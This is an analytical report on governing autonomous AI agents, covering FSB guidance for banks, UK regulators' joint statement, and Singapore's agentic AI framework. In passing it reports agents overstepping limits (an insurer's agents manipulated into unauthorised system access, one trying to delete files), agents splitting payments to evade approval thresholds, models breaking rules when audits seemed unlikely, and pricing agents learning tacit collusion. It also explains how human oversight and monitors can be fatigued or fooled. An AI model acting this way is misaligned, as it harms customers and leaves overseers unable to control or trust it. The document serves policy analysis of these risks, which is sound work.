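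Regulators could coordinate the US exchanges because there were few of them and they already had rules for their members. An exchange can also turn a firm away or suspend it. But agents can send emails or visit websites without joining anything. The closest equivalents to an exchange will probably be systems whose operators already control access, such as payment systems or a government benefits system. Those operators could require agents to identify themselves, limit how fast each one acts and suspend those that cause trouble.

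Even there, the operator would have to decide what should trigger a halt. A stock exchange can use a 7% fall in an index that traders already watch. A benefits office would have to choose its own measure, perhaps the share of claims that agents close in an hour, and work out how much that figure varies on a normal day. It would also have to decide what happens to claimants while the system is paused. A shareholder can usually wait 15 minutes to sell, but a claimant moving from one benefit to another may have no income until the office restarts the system.

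## The Financial Stability Board: from approving decisions to setting limits

By law, trading firms must put automatic limits on their programs. Banks and insurers use AI for credit checks, claims, payments and customer service, but the global guidance on those uses is voluntary. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft guidance in June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. The final version gives stronger advice on agents and drops a suggestion that firms treat them as "synthetic employees".

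The draft, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), sets out 12 practices that firms can adapt to their size and to the risk of each use. The FSB intended them as voluntary advice, not as an international standard. The law firm Orrick (2026) points out that the FSB did not develop them for the risks of frontier models, although some of them would help with those risks. But in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), another law firm, Skadden, considers the practices likely to influence how supervisors work, so a bank that ignored them might have to explain why.

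### Six forms of oversight

Sound Practice 10 calls for human oversight that suits the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. The FSB considers oversight effective when people have enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The EU AI Act also requires competence and authority, but does not mention incentive. A bank employee whose bonus depends on how many payments she clears has a reason not to stop one, however well trained she is. The FSB therefore suggests performance measures that reward the quality of an overseer's decisions.

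The draft then describes six common forms of oversight, which a firm can combine.

| Form | What people do | Example or suggested use in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Health insurance claims, where accuracy may matter more than speed |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from AI that monitors other AI | Firms with a growing number of AI uses |
| Human-on-the-loop | Intervene periodically or only when necessary | A chatbot that alerts staff when a customer seems frustrated |
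| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy to allow, set guardrails and manage the overall impact | Highly autonomous AI, such as agents |
| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the system | Algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Let customers appeal against an outcome | Refused loans |

The FSB matches agents with human-in-command, the form of oversight furthest from individual decisions. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* quotes the FSB's reason, that "AI agents pose a distinct challenge for human oversight". An agent may depart from what the firm intended without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly. Someone who sets limits in advance does not have to keep up with the agent afterwards, so human-in-command avoids the human-pace assumption, but that person must anticipate what could go wrong.

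Human-in-command can be used alongside the other forms of oversight. For example, a bank could set an agent's limits in advance, have a second AI system watch for unusual behaviour, and give customers a way to appeal. The draft's kill switch, a stop control, can also work gradually by handing tasks back to people, but only if they still know how to do the work. A bank that replaced 40 payment clerks with an agent two years ago could switch the agent off but might have nobody to take over. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final text lists workforce deskilling among the risks of AI.

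### Limits for an agent that makes payments

Suppose a bank offers small businesses an agent that reads and pays suppliers' invoices. The FSB's draft suggests giving each agent its own identifier, so that the bank can tell which one sent a payment. The agent and any sub-agents it uses should have only the permissions their tasks require. The bank should also define which actions it prohibits and which need a person's approval, such as high-risk actions and steps outside the agent's original scope.

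The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the draft as stricter where agents handle money. The FSB proposed having one or two people approve payments above a certain value, restricting direct access to payment systems, and recording every transaction an agent makes.

These controls have different effects. If the agent has no direct access to the payment system, a person must carry out each payment, and the bank returns to human-in-the-loop oversight. That may be acceptable for a few large transfers a day, but it would remove most of the benefit of an agent that pays hundreds of small invoices.

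A value threshold lets the agent work quickly but leaves a gap. With a threshold of £10,000, the agent could make 400 payments of £2,500, worth £1 million in total, without asking anyone. It could also settle a £30,000 invoice in four instalments of £7,500. An agent whose instructions emphasise paying on time may do this to avoid a delay, without intending to evade the control. A limit on the total paid per hour or per supplier would close much of this gap, just as brokers' limits apply to a customer's combined orders as well as to single ones.

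The FSB also advised firms to monitor which tools and data an agent uses while it carries out a task. An invoice agent that starts to read the records of personal customers may be exceeding its task even if every payment it makes is correct. Firms usually monitor a model differently, by comparing its outputs with what later happened.

### Finding out whether the reviewer is paying attention

The draft recommends that firms study patterns in reviewers' decisions. If a reviewer consistently approves an agent's recommendations without changes, the firm should investigate whether she is rubber-stamping them. Frequent overrides could mean that the agent is poorly suited to its task.

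Approval rates alone are a weak test of a reviewer. Suppose one payment in 200 is wrong and a reviewer sees 400 payments a day. A perfect reviewer would reject two on an average day, but on about one day in seven there would be none to reject, and her record would match that of a colleague who approved everything unread. The FSB asks firms to assess whether overseers are effective. The bank could do this directly, and tell the two reviewers apart sooner, by planting false invoices among the real ones and counting how many each reviewer stops.

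Criminals could take advantage of tired reviewers. Stephen T, who responded to the consultation as an individual, describes attackers sending many harmless-looking agent requests to get reviewers into the habit of approving them, then sending a harmful one. A bank would make this attack easier if it handled a rise in requests by asking its reviewers to work faster.

The draft also allows machines to do most of the monitoring, although the firm and its staff remain accountable. Firms should set triggers for moving between forms of oversight, based on how the system performs or what users ask for. For the payment agent, a person might start by approving every payment, switch to approving only those above a threshold after three months with few errors, and return to approving all of them if errors increase. But a monitor built on the same model as the agent may miss the same errors, so firms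 should calculate the error rate partly from customers' complaints and reconciled accounts.

### What the final text changed

The final text keeps the structure of 12 non-binding practices. According to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, the FSB now calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB attributed the stronger advice to responses to the draft, growing interest in agents among financial firms, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

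The draft had already mentioned approval "at appropriate checkpoints", as part of one item in a list of 12 possible steps for generative AI and agents. The final text in October gives approval triggers more prominence and ties them to risk. The amount of a payment is only a rough measure of risk. A £20,000 rent payment to the same landlord as last month may be safer than a £200 payment to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday. A risk-based trigger could depend on whether the payee is new, whether the bank could recover the money and whether the request is unusual for that customer.

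Something outside the agent has to enforce the trigger, as with a spending limit. DIGIT describes a case study from the final report in which a large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. Anyone who can manipulate an agent into deleting a file may also be able to manipulate it into not asking first.

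The earlier calculation for a recruitment agent showed that better triggers prevent little harm if reviewers miss most of the problems in the cases they review. A bank that sets careful triggers should therefore also test its reviewers.

### Should a bank treat an agent as an employee?

The last item in the draft's list suggested that firms adapt their human resources controls as they use more agents, "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". The final text omits this suggestion. According to The Express Tribune, it instead asks firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

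Treating agents like staff has practical merits. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* interprets the analogy as a matter of identity, access rights and assigned responsibility, which banks already know how to manage for people. A new payments clerk gets a login, access to the systems she needs, a spending limit and a manager. When she changes jobs, the bank removes the access she no longer needs. An agent set up for a three-month project and then forgotten may keep its access for years. A bank that handled agents like staff would at least have a procedure for removing that access.

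The CMA also compares agents with employees, but its comparison is about who is responsible to the customer, and it holds regardless of how the agent reasons. The FSB's comparison was about which internal controls to apply, so it depends much more on whether agents behave like people.

Many controls on staff work because people have something to lose. A clerk who diverts a payment risks her job and possibly prison. Threatening an agent with dismissal does not work in the same way, and a firm should not expect a written penalty to deter it. In the purchasing experiment described earlier, some models broke a rule more often when their instructions stated the fine and the low chance of an audit.

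Staff also fill gaps in their instructions with common sense. If a manager tells a clerk to clear all overdue invoices by Friday, the clerk will probably still question one from a company nobody has heard of. An agent may pay it because that completes the task. But an agent might also notice a duplicate invoice that a clerk would miss. The bank can't assume that the agent's mistakes will be the ones its staff training was designed to prevent.

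The analogy is especially risky when one agent checks another. Banks often require two employees to approve a large payment. If each misses 10% of false invoices and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. Two agents built on the same model may miss the same invoices, so close to 10% could get past both. A bank that applied its two-person rule directly to agents would record two approvals but might get little more protection than a single check provides.

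A bank may review a clerk's access once a year, but an agent can misuse excessive access within minutes. The FSB's draft acknowledged that access management for human users has limitations when applied to agents, and recommended permissions that change in real time according to context, such as what the user is doing.

The FSB was probably right to remove the phrase. The draft listed the useful controls separately, including identifiers, minimum permissions and documented responsibility, so they do not depend on it. The analogy mostly added an assumption that methods for managing people would also work on agents. A firm can still use its staff procedures as a checklist if it asks why each one works on people.

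### Agents as models

Another established way for banks to handle AI is to treat it as a model. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. They defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. They also asked for "effective challenge", meaning that objective, informed people examine the model's assumptions and limits and can get the model changed.

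A credit-scoring system fits this definition well. The bank can check its estimates against later defaults, and a loan officer can consider the score before acting. The payment agent may contain models that meet the definition, such as one that estimates the chance of fraud, but sending the payment is not an estimate. A validator could confirm that the fraud scores are accurate and never examine whether the agent splits invoices to stay under a threshold.

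The 2011 approach is still useful for the parts of an agent that make predictions, and its emphasis on independent challenge suits the whole agent. The bank would need to apply that challenge to sequences of actions as well as estimates. The FSB's draft moves in this direction by suggesting that firms, when monitoring agents, regularly assess particular actions and their consequences as well as outputs.

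### What the industry asked for

The FSB (2026) received responses from banking and insurance associations, AI companies and individuals. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other capital-market firms, sent one of the more detailed responses. GFMA (2026) generally supported the practices and thought they struck an appropriate balance between AI as a whole and newer forms such as agents. It wanted the practices to stay flexible and technology-neutral, and it asked the FSB not to let supervisors turn the case studies into requirements.

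GFMA asked the FSB to avoid language that could imply a person must oversee every use of AI. It argued that automated controls, alerts and independent testing may work better for lower-risk uses than manual reviews that add nothing. The evidence on approval fatigue gives this argument some support. An employee who gets used to approving summaries of internal meetings without checking them may start to do the same with payments.

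This request is compatible with the FSB's stricter final advice, which concerns higher-risk uses. US regulators have been sympathetic to the distinction. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chairs the FSB committee to which GFMA addressed its letter. In a July speech, she argued for lighter regulation of low-risk AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). Deciding who determines that a use is low-risk is harder. An agent that only drafts payment instructions may seem harmless until the bank connects it to the system that sends them, so the firm should repeat the classification whenever an agent gains a new tool.

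GFMA also argued that firms can't oversee what suppliers won't show them. A bank that buys an agent may not learn how the developer trained the underlying model or when the model changed. Large developers often offer their own safety controls and logs, and a bank that uses several developers must build separate monitoring for each. GFMA asked for responsibility to be divided more clearly along the supply chain and for developers to disclose important changes promptly. It has an interest in moving responsibility away from its members, but the problem is real. Under the draft, a bank without enough information should test the agent more, restrict it to less important tasks, oversee it more closely or, if none of these is enough, decline to use it.

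### Risks that build up across firms

The FSB's job is to monitor the financial system as a whole, but its practices are for individual firms. The draft partly drops the single-system assumption by recommending tests of how agents interact with other agents, both before and after deployment. A bank can do this thoroughly with its own agents, but it can only simulate those of other banks because it doesn't know their instructions and limits.

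A criminal could move £90,000 through 30 banks in amounts of £3,000. If each bank's agents ask for approval only above £10,000, no person would review any of the transfers. Stephen T raises this kind of problem, warning that agents could complete in seconds the chains of transfers that money launderers now spread over days. Activity that looks low-risk to each institution can be high-risk in aggregate, and no single institution sees the full pattern. Lowering every bank's threshold to £2,000 would catch this scheme, but it would require many more approvals, and the criminal could avoid review again by moving £1,800 through each of 50 banks.

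Firms that depend on the same AI supplier create a different shared risk. The FSB's draft asks each firm to document its suppliers, manage its own concentration risk and plan an exit, perhaps to another provider or to manual work. Suppose ten banks run their payment agents on one developer's model and all name the same second developer as their fallback. If the first developer's service failed and the second had spare capacity for only three banks, the other seven banks' plans would fail, even though each plan might be sensible on its own.

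GFMA asked the FSB to recognise such dependence as a systemic risk instead of leaving each firm to manage it. It also named risks that could arise even if every supplier stayed online. Similar models could fail at the same time in a market crisis, or lead firms to make similar investment decisions that worsen a fall in prices. GFMA considers the practices for individual firms a foundation for assessing these risks, which is a weaker claim than saying they control them.

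The draft does encourage firms to work together, by sharing information about incidents and near misses and by running joint exercises with AI suppliers. In Britain, a forum of public bodies and financial firms maintains a library of scenarios for such exercises. The 2026 edition includes a scenario in which an attacker uses AI agents to get around a firm's internal controls, create staff accounts and commit large-scale fraud. The ten banks could learn from an exercise that they share a fallback, but only if they all take part and someone compares their plans.

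Financial authorities are better placed to make that comparison. Under the draft, firms would already keep inventories of their AI uses and registers of their suppliers. If supervisors collected these records in a common format, they could count how many banks rely on each model and how many name the same replacement. They would then need power over the suppliers. GFMA points to the UK's regime for critical third parties, which lets financial regulators oversee important suppliers directly, but notes that financial rules often do not apply to suppliers in other countries.

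Inventories would not catch the launderer with accounts at 30 banks. Catching the launderer requires information about transactions while the money is still moving. A payment-system operator may have this information, but a supervisor reading quarterly returns does not. It would also help if the operator could tell which payments came from agents, but the identifiers banks give their own agents are of little use for this unless other institutions can recognise them.

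## UK regulators: existing law already applies

While the FSB wrote new advice for agents, Britain's main digital regulators started from the laws they already enforce. On 30 October 2026, four of them published a joint statement on how those laws apply to personal AI agents. If they are right, much of the apparent misfit between the law and agents is not a fault in the law, because a business has the same obligations to its customers whether a person or an agent deals with them.

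### The joint statement and its legal force

The four regulators that issued the statement through the DRCF are the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the communications regulator Ofcom and the data-protection regulator, which became the Information Commission in September but is still widely known as the ICO. *DRCF* (Rijo, 2026) describes the forum as a voluntary body that makes no rules and takes no enforcement decisions. The statement therefore has no legal force of its own, and each regulator remains responsible for its own area of law. One agent can concern all four regulators, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the DRCF gives the example of a retail assistant.

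The regulators agree that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the business that uses it. The law firm Ashurst finds this principle in a paper the forum published in March. Neely's *AI agents* (2026) reports that Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said in October that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* in November 2026. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA holds a regulated firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance whether the firm built the agent or bought it.

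SCL's *When AI Acts* points out that a business's contract with its supplier can settle who bears a loss, but the business remains liable to the regulator.

### The case that nothing is missing

To decide whether the retailer broke the rule against misleading shoppers, a court looks at whether what the retailer told the shopper was false or left out something important, and whether the message was likely to affect her decision. The test doesn't depend on how long the refund agent took to write the message, how many models it used or whether an employee read it first, so the rule still applies when the system is faster or more complicated.

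The agent's speed increases the retailer's legal exposure. If the agent wrongly refuses 1,000 refunds in a morning, the retailer is responsible for 1,000 breaches. On this view, speed is a poor excuse because the retailer chose to run the agent that fast. If the retailer can't check the agent quickly enough, it can limit the agent to simpler cases or stop using it.

Duties defined by outcome also let each business choose its own safeguards, and a retailer usually knows more about its refunds than a regulator does. These duties don't require a legal definition of an agent, so no business can avoid them by arguing that its product isn't one. The European Commission makes the narrower claim that the AI Act's definitions are broad enough to cover agents. Businesses seem to like the British approach. The law firm Wiggin reports that those who spoke to the DRCF did not want separate rules for "agentic"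 and "non-agentic" tools, and preferred duties that depend on what a system does, how autonomous it is and how much risk it creates.

The approach has had some early results. Meta told the CMA about its plans for Muse several weeks before the UK launch and, after discussions, made its terms and conditions fairer to consumers, without any new legislation. The ICO reported that ten of the largest developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that agents run on, had changed their data-protection practices or promised to. These improvements to terms and practices don't show how the agents behave, and the CMA is still examining how Muse works in practice.

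The CMA could discuss Meta's terms before launch because Meta approached it, but not all companies have been as forthcoming. The four regulators complained to ministers on 16 November that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

At a more basic level, the argument from outcomes does not fit some important UK rules. These depend instead on whether rival firms agreed on a price, whether a person took part in a decision, or whether a business had permission to give financial advice. Using an agent can change the answer to each question.

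### Parallel prices without an agreement

The Competition Act 1998 bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice falls short of an agreement but involves some contact through which rivals coordinate. A firm that simply watches a competitor's public prices and matches them acts lawfully.

Suppose two online shops sell the same kettle, which costs each of them £30. Shoppers buy 1,000 a week from whichever shop is cheaper, or 500 from each if the prices are equal. At £40, each shop makes a profit of £5,000 a week. If one cuts its price to £38 and the other takes a week to notice, the first sells all 1,000 and makes £8,000. If the other shop's pricing agent matches the cut within a second, both sell 500 at £38 and make £4,000. An agent that has learned this will leave the price at £40.

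Customers then pay about as much as they would if the shops had formed a cartel, even though neither shop has contacted the other. The argument from outcomes doesn't account for speed. When a rival matches price cuts instantly, a shop has no reward for cutting its prices. In experiments, pricing agents have learned to keep prices high without instructions to collude.

According to the law firm Reed Smith, the CMA is concerned about "agentic collusion", in which several businesses' agents set prices in a way that weakens competition. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, notes that the CMA raises this risk even where the people behind the agents have no explicit agreement, and expects closer scrutiny of how agents deal with one another. But the CMA's concern does not widen the statutory ban, and it would struggle to prove a concerted practice if the two shops' agents only read public prices.

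Existing law works better when competitors have some contact. In 2016, the CMA fined Trod, an online poster seller, for agreeing with a rival not to undercut each other on Amazon. Trod had used pricing software to carry out the agreement, but this made no difference to the result. If two shops' agents exchanged messages about next week's prices, the CMA could reasonably treat them like emails between two sales managers. The same could apply if both shops gave confidential sales data to one supplier whose agent set prices for both.

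A defender of existing law could add that parallel pricing is not new. Neighbouring petrol stations have long been able to watch each other's signs, and Parliament has not banned them from matching prices. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can also investigate a whole market, even if no one has broken the law, and order changes if some feature of that market harms competition. It could, for example, limit how often shops change their prices. But an investigation can take 18 months or longer, and the shops would not have to repay what customers had already overpaid. This is a coverage gap with a slow remedy, and its importance depends on how often pricing agents produce this result in real markets.

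### A person somewhere in the process

UK data-protection law used to prohibit significant decisions about people based solely on automated processing, with a few exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this. An organisation can now make many such decisions if it tells the people affected and lets them comment on the decision, contest it and get a person to intervene. Tight restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

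These safeguards apply only to decisions with no "meaningful human involvement". Suppose a UK employer uses the recruitment agent from the earlier example, and an employee glances at each rejection and clicks "approve". If that click counts as meaningful, the employer doesn't have to offer rejected applicants the safeguards they would get if no one reviewed the decisions.

The word "meaningful" is there to rule out approval by a click without any reading, which should fail the test. Proving that a reviewer paid attention is harder, because an attentive reviewer and an inattentive one can leave the same record. In Anthropic's test with programmers, people who were supposed to be checking commands stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. An employer could plant errors to get some evidence of whether its reviewer makes a difference. If the reviewer caught only 14% of them, the employer would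 have difficulty calling the involvement meaningful.

An agent's work also contains several decisions, and a person may be involved in only some of them. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, the agent rejects 950, and a recruiter carefully reads the remaining 50 applications. Her involvement is meaningful only for those 50 people, because the agent had rejected the others before she started. If the employer describes its hiring process as human-led, that could be accurate for the interviews but wrong for nearly everyone who applied.

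The employer can avoid the dispute by treating all 950 rejections as automated and offering the safeguards. If 5% of those applicants ask for a review and each review takes ten minutes, the recruiter needs about eight hours. Reading all 950 applications at the same pace would take 158 hours. A strength of the UK rule is that the human work grows with the number of complaints rather than decisions. However, the safeguards help only people who realise that something may have gone wrong, and an applicant with a career break can't tell from a polite rejection that the agent marked her down for it.

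On 31 March 2026, the ICO began consulting on draft guidance about automated decisions, Shadow AI Watch reports. For agents, the most useful addition to the guidance would be a way to decide which of their many steps count as decisions about a person.

### A personal agent buys the wrong investment

Suppose a user asks her personal agent to find a better return on £8,000 of savings. The agent doesn't ask when she will need the money, and buys units in a fund that holds shares. Six months later she needs the money for a deposit on a flat, but the fund has fallen 15% and she has lost £1,200.

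A human financial adviser who made this mistake would probably have to compensate her. The adviser's firm would need authorisation from the FCA, and she could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The company behind the agent may need authorisation too, even if it considers itself a technology provider. The FCA does not accept that label as a defence and, according to Albu, tells technology companies and social media platforms to look at what their agents do, since payment services, credit broking and financial advice may all require authorisation.

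An agent can be hard to classify because what it does can change from one conversation to the next. It might list ten funds with their charges, which is information, and in a later conversation recommend one of them after the user mentions her salary and plans, which looks much more like advice. The FCA acknowledges that such questions can be complex when a language model relies on personal context. It also expects some products to come within its rules as they develop, so it plans to keep assessing them after launch.

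If the company needed authorisation and didn't have it, the FCA could act against it, but the ombudsman generally could not hear the user's complaint. She may have another remedy under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which sometimes lets a customer recover her money from an authorised firm if she dealt with it because of something an unauthorised business said or did. The investment platform that sold her the fund could therefore have to pay for the agent's mistake, although a court can uphold the sale. She would first have to show that the agent had carried out a regulated activity.

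The platform has its own obligations under the Consumer Duty, the FCA's rule that firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial objectives. It may have displayed a clear warning that the fund could fall in value, but only the agent read it. The FCA has told firms to prepare for customers who use agents, so a platform can hardly call this unforeseeable. It could send the warning directly to the user and wait for her reply. The CMA suggests something similar in a case study of a personal shopping and finance agent. According to Ashurst, the safeguards there include mandatory confirmation.

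It is also unclear whether the purchase binds her at all. The law has established rules on whether a customer is bound when a human agent exceeds their instructions, and on when she can sue the agent. The law firm Bristows regards it as an open question whether AI agents are "agents" in this legal sense, since they have no legal personality. CMS's *AI shopping agents* calls the application of UK consumer law to such tools "uncertain and untested". Courts have not yet ruled on it, and will do so only after some customers have lost money and sued.

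### Where the regulators have doubts

The regulators' public position is firmer than some of their own work suggests. The DRCF's *Key Takeaways* post (April 2026) reported on its first series of discussions with companies that develop agents. According to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026), the DRCF's view is that autonomous systems blur liability, consent and user control. Wiggin quotes the DRCF's warning that cascading errors and opaque dealings between agents "may make it harder to establish responsibility".

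The DRCF had raised similar problems ten days earlier in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), the March paper in which Ashurst found the principle about autonomy. The paper carries a notice that it does not represent the regulators' policy, so it would be unfair to treat its list of risks as an admission that the law has failed, but its reassuring passages don't represent their policy either.

The ICO's announcement of 8 October is better evidence of doubt, because the ICO also acted. According to Neely, it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests in which agents reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems. The ICO has not found that any of them broke the law, and its enquiries continue. It also acknowledged that the way developers train foundation models creates technical challenges for complying with data-protection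 law, and said it was talking to the government about that law's limits. A regulator can therefore insist that the law applies while doubting that everyone can comply with it. The ICO's acknowledgement concerns training, though, so it does not show that the law fails when a retailer runs a refund agent.

On the same day, the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence about agents, which will inform guidance and a statutory code. A statutory code has more weight than ordinary guidance because courts and the ICO must take it into account where it is relevant, although breaking it is not automatically unlawful. The ICO would have little reason to write one if businesses could already work out what to do from the statement that existing law applies.

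Coordination is another weak point. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* argues that agents expose gaps because they trigger duties under several regimes at once, and British regulators each cover one area. For example, a retailer might keep every conversation its agent has to find shoppers the agent misled, but data-protection law requires it to keep no more personal data than it needs. The regulators can agree on a sensible retention period, but nobody can impose one on them. According to Rijo, a House of Lords committee recommended in 2021 giving the regulators' forum statutory power to resolve conflicts between its members. The government refused, saying this could confuse the regulators' independence and accountability.

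The discussion largely leaves out public services. Loosemore complains that nobody senior in government has published a position on how public services should deal with agents acting for citizens. The CMA's rules concern businesses and their customers, so they would not help a benefits office decide whether to accept a claim that someone's personal agent had filled in. The DRCF's joint letter (2026) went to the Chancellor and three other ministers, but it dealt with what the regulators expect of firms.

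### Who pays, and what to do beforehand

Holding a business responsible for its agent settles most disputes between the business and its customers, but does less to determine who ultimately bears the cost. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. A small retailer may have to compensate shoppers for a fault in a model that it could not inspect or repair. Whether it can recover the money depends on a contract that a much larger company probably wrote.

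Liability also prevents less harm than its defenders suggest if few victims complain. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 1,000 shoppers £40 each. If 100 of them object and get their money, the retailer pays £4,000 and keeps £36,000. Only a CMA investigation would reverse that, and the CMA would first have to learn about the other 900. The four regulators have opened an online form where people can describe their experiences with agents, which will help with problems customers notice.

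Even a business that fully accepts its liability needs to know what precautions to take. According to Albu, the FCA presents some of its expectations as questions for firms to work through. These questions might apply as follows to a bank whose customers have started to use personal agents.

| Question for the firm | What the bank would need |
|---|---|
| How can it tell that it is dealing with an agent? | A reliable signal, because an agent using a customer's login may look like the customer |
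| What consents are in place? | A record from the customer, not just the agent's word |
| What may the agent do? | Limits on amounts, payees and products that the bank's own systems can enforce |
| How can customers get help? | Staff who can see what the agent did and suspend its access |
| Should the bank accept payments an agent instructs? | A decision about who bears the loss if the agent gets it wrong |

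The bank can deal with the third and fourth of the FCA's questions by itself. The first two depend partly on the companies that make agents, because the bank needs their agents to identify themselves and prove what the customer authorised. US standards bodies are working on methods for both. Until there is an agreed method, one bank might block every agent it detects while another accepts them all, and each could argue that it had considered the FCA's questions carefully.

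The forum's March paper proposes one way to divide the work. Claw Times, citing the accountancy body ICAEW, reports that the paper assigns logging and emergency shutdowns to model providers, risk controls for the particular setting to system providers, and oversight and reporting to deployers. A business can use this division to work out what to ask a supplier for, so it is more useful than a general reminder that the business is responsible. But the paper is explicitly not policy, so a retailer can't insist on the division if a supplier refuses.

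The last question in the table needs an answer from a regulator or a court. UK payment rules generally require a bank to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. If a customer tells her agent to spend up to £300 on a TV and it spends £900, it is unclear whether she authorised none of the payment, £300 of it or all of it. The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers, which would be a good place to settle this before banks decide it themselves in their terms.

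## Singapore: a government framework written for agents

Singapore's government wrote new guidance for agents, whereas Britain's regulators explained how existing laws apply to them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, launched it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. IMDA published a revised version on 20 May after more than 60 companies commented. Compliance is voluntary, although Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

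IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is its freedom to decide how to reach a goal. A coding agent that may search every file but change none has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. Removing a tool limits the damage a mistake can do, and making the agent follow a fixed procedure makes mistakes less likely.

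### What Singapore advised in 2020

The new framework builds on PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), which covers AI in general and is also voluntary. (IMDA serves as the PDPC, Singapore's data-protection commission.) Under the 2020 framework, organisations should choose a level of human involvement based on the likelihood and severity of harm. A shop that recommends groceries, for example, may not need anyone to oversee individual recommendations.

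Even then, the PDPC did not assume that people could always review decisions as fast as systems made them. In a footnote, it described human approval of each decision as unfeasible in high-speed trading. The ride-hailing company Grab, one of the PDPC's examples, allocated over 5,000 trips a minute without human review, partly because a poor allocation rarely endangers anyone. The PDPC also recognised that some harm appears only at group level, as when many investors follow the same stock recommendations and make the market more volatile.

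Speed alone therefore didn't make the 2020 framework out of date. Its main limitation for agents is that it treats harm as the result of a decision about someone. Most of its operational advice concerns data and models, and it offers little help in deciding which systems an agent may enter or what it may change there.

### Limits set before the agent starts

In the first part of the 2026 framework, IMDA recommends that an organisation assess what an agent could damage and how likely it is to go wrong, considering its access to sensitive data and outside systems, the complexity of its task and whether its actions can be undone. The 2020 advice on choosing a level of human involvement mentioned reversibility only in a footnote.

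The organisation should then give the agent only the tools and data it needs, write a procedure for it to follow where the work allows, and have a way to take it offline. IMDA prefers limits that the agent cannot ignore, so an organisation should block a forbidden tool rather than instruct the agent not to use it.

The advice on identity and permissions is also new. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, recorded in a central system and linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Its permissions should normally expire and be non-transferable, and should not exceed those of the person who authorised it. For example, a recruiter who can't open salary records should not be able to give her agent access to them. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems don't work well when one agent serves several people with different permissions, or when an agent creates further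 agents.

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, describes in a case study how it set limits for the agent that handles the company's internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets and requests for access, went into the lowest tier. The agent completes these with the user who asked, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, such as diagnosing a failed connection between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

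Dayos considers every action in the lowest tier reversible, which is doubtful for access requests. IT staff can withdraw access the agent should not have granted, but they can't take back what an employee read or copied in the meantime. A company that adopts these tiers should classify access requests by the resource requested. The agent could then grant access to a shared calendar, while an engineer decides who may see the payroll folder.

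### Where a person has to approve

The 2020 framework mainly helps an organisation choose a level of human involvement for an entire use of AI. The second part of the new framework recommends checkpoints within an agent's work. An agent should ask for approval before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and before irreversible ones, such as making payments. It should also ask when its behaviour is unusual, for instance if it picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own conditions, such as a spending limit. The Financial Stability Board later gave similar advice on approval triggers in finance.

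IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear. For a complicated task, letting a person edit the agent's plan may work better than asking for a yes or no. For a high-risk action, the organisation can require a written reason. If the agent cannot reach a supervisor, the system should refuse the action.

The Chinese technology company Tencent applies some of these ideas in CodeBuddy, a coding agent its engineers use. CodeBuddy's default permissions depend on the type of action.

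| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Read files | No approval needed |
| Edit files | Approval lasts for one session |
| Run a command on the computer | Approval is permanent for that project or command |
| Fetch something from the web | Approval needed |
| Use an outside tool | Rules allow it, forbid it or require approval, with an extra check on new connections |

Approval for a command lasts longer than approval for an edit to one file, even though a command can do far more damage. Tencent compensates by monitoring commands as they run. If an engineer has approved a command that downloads documentation and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can request approval again. The engineer sees fewer requests, but her protection then depends on the software detecting the change.

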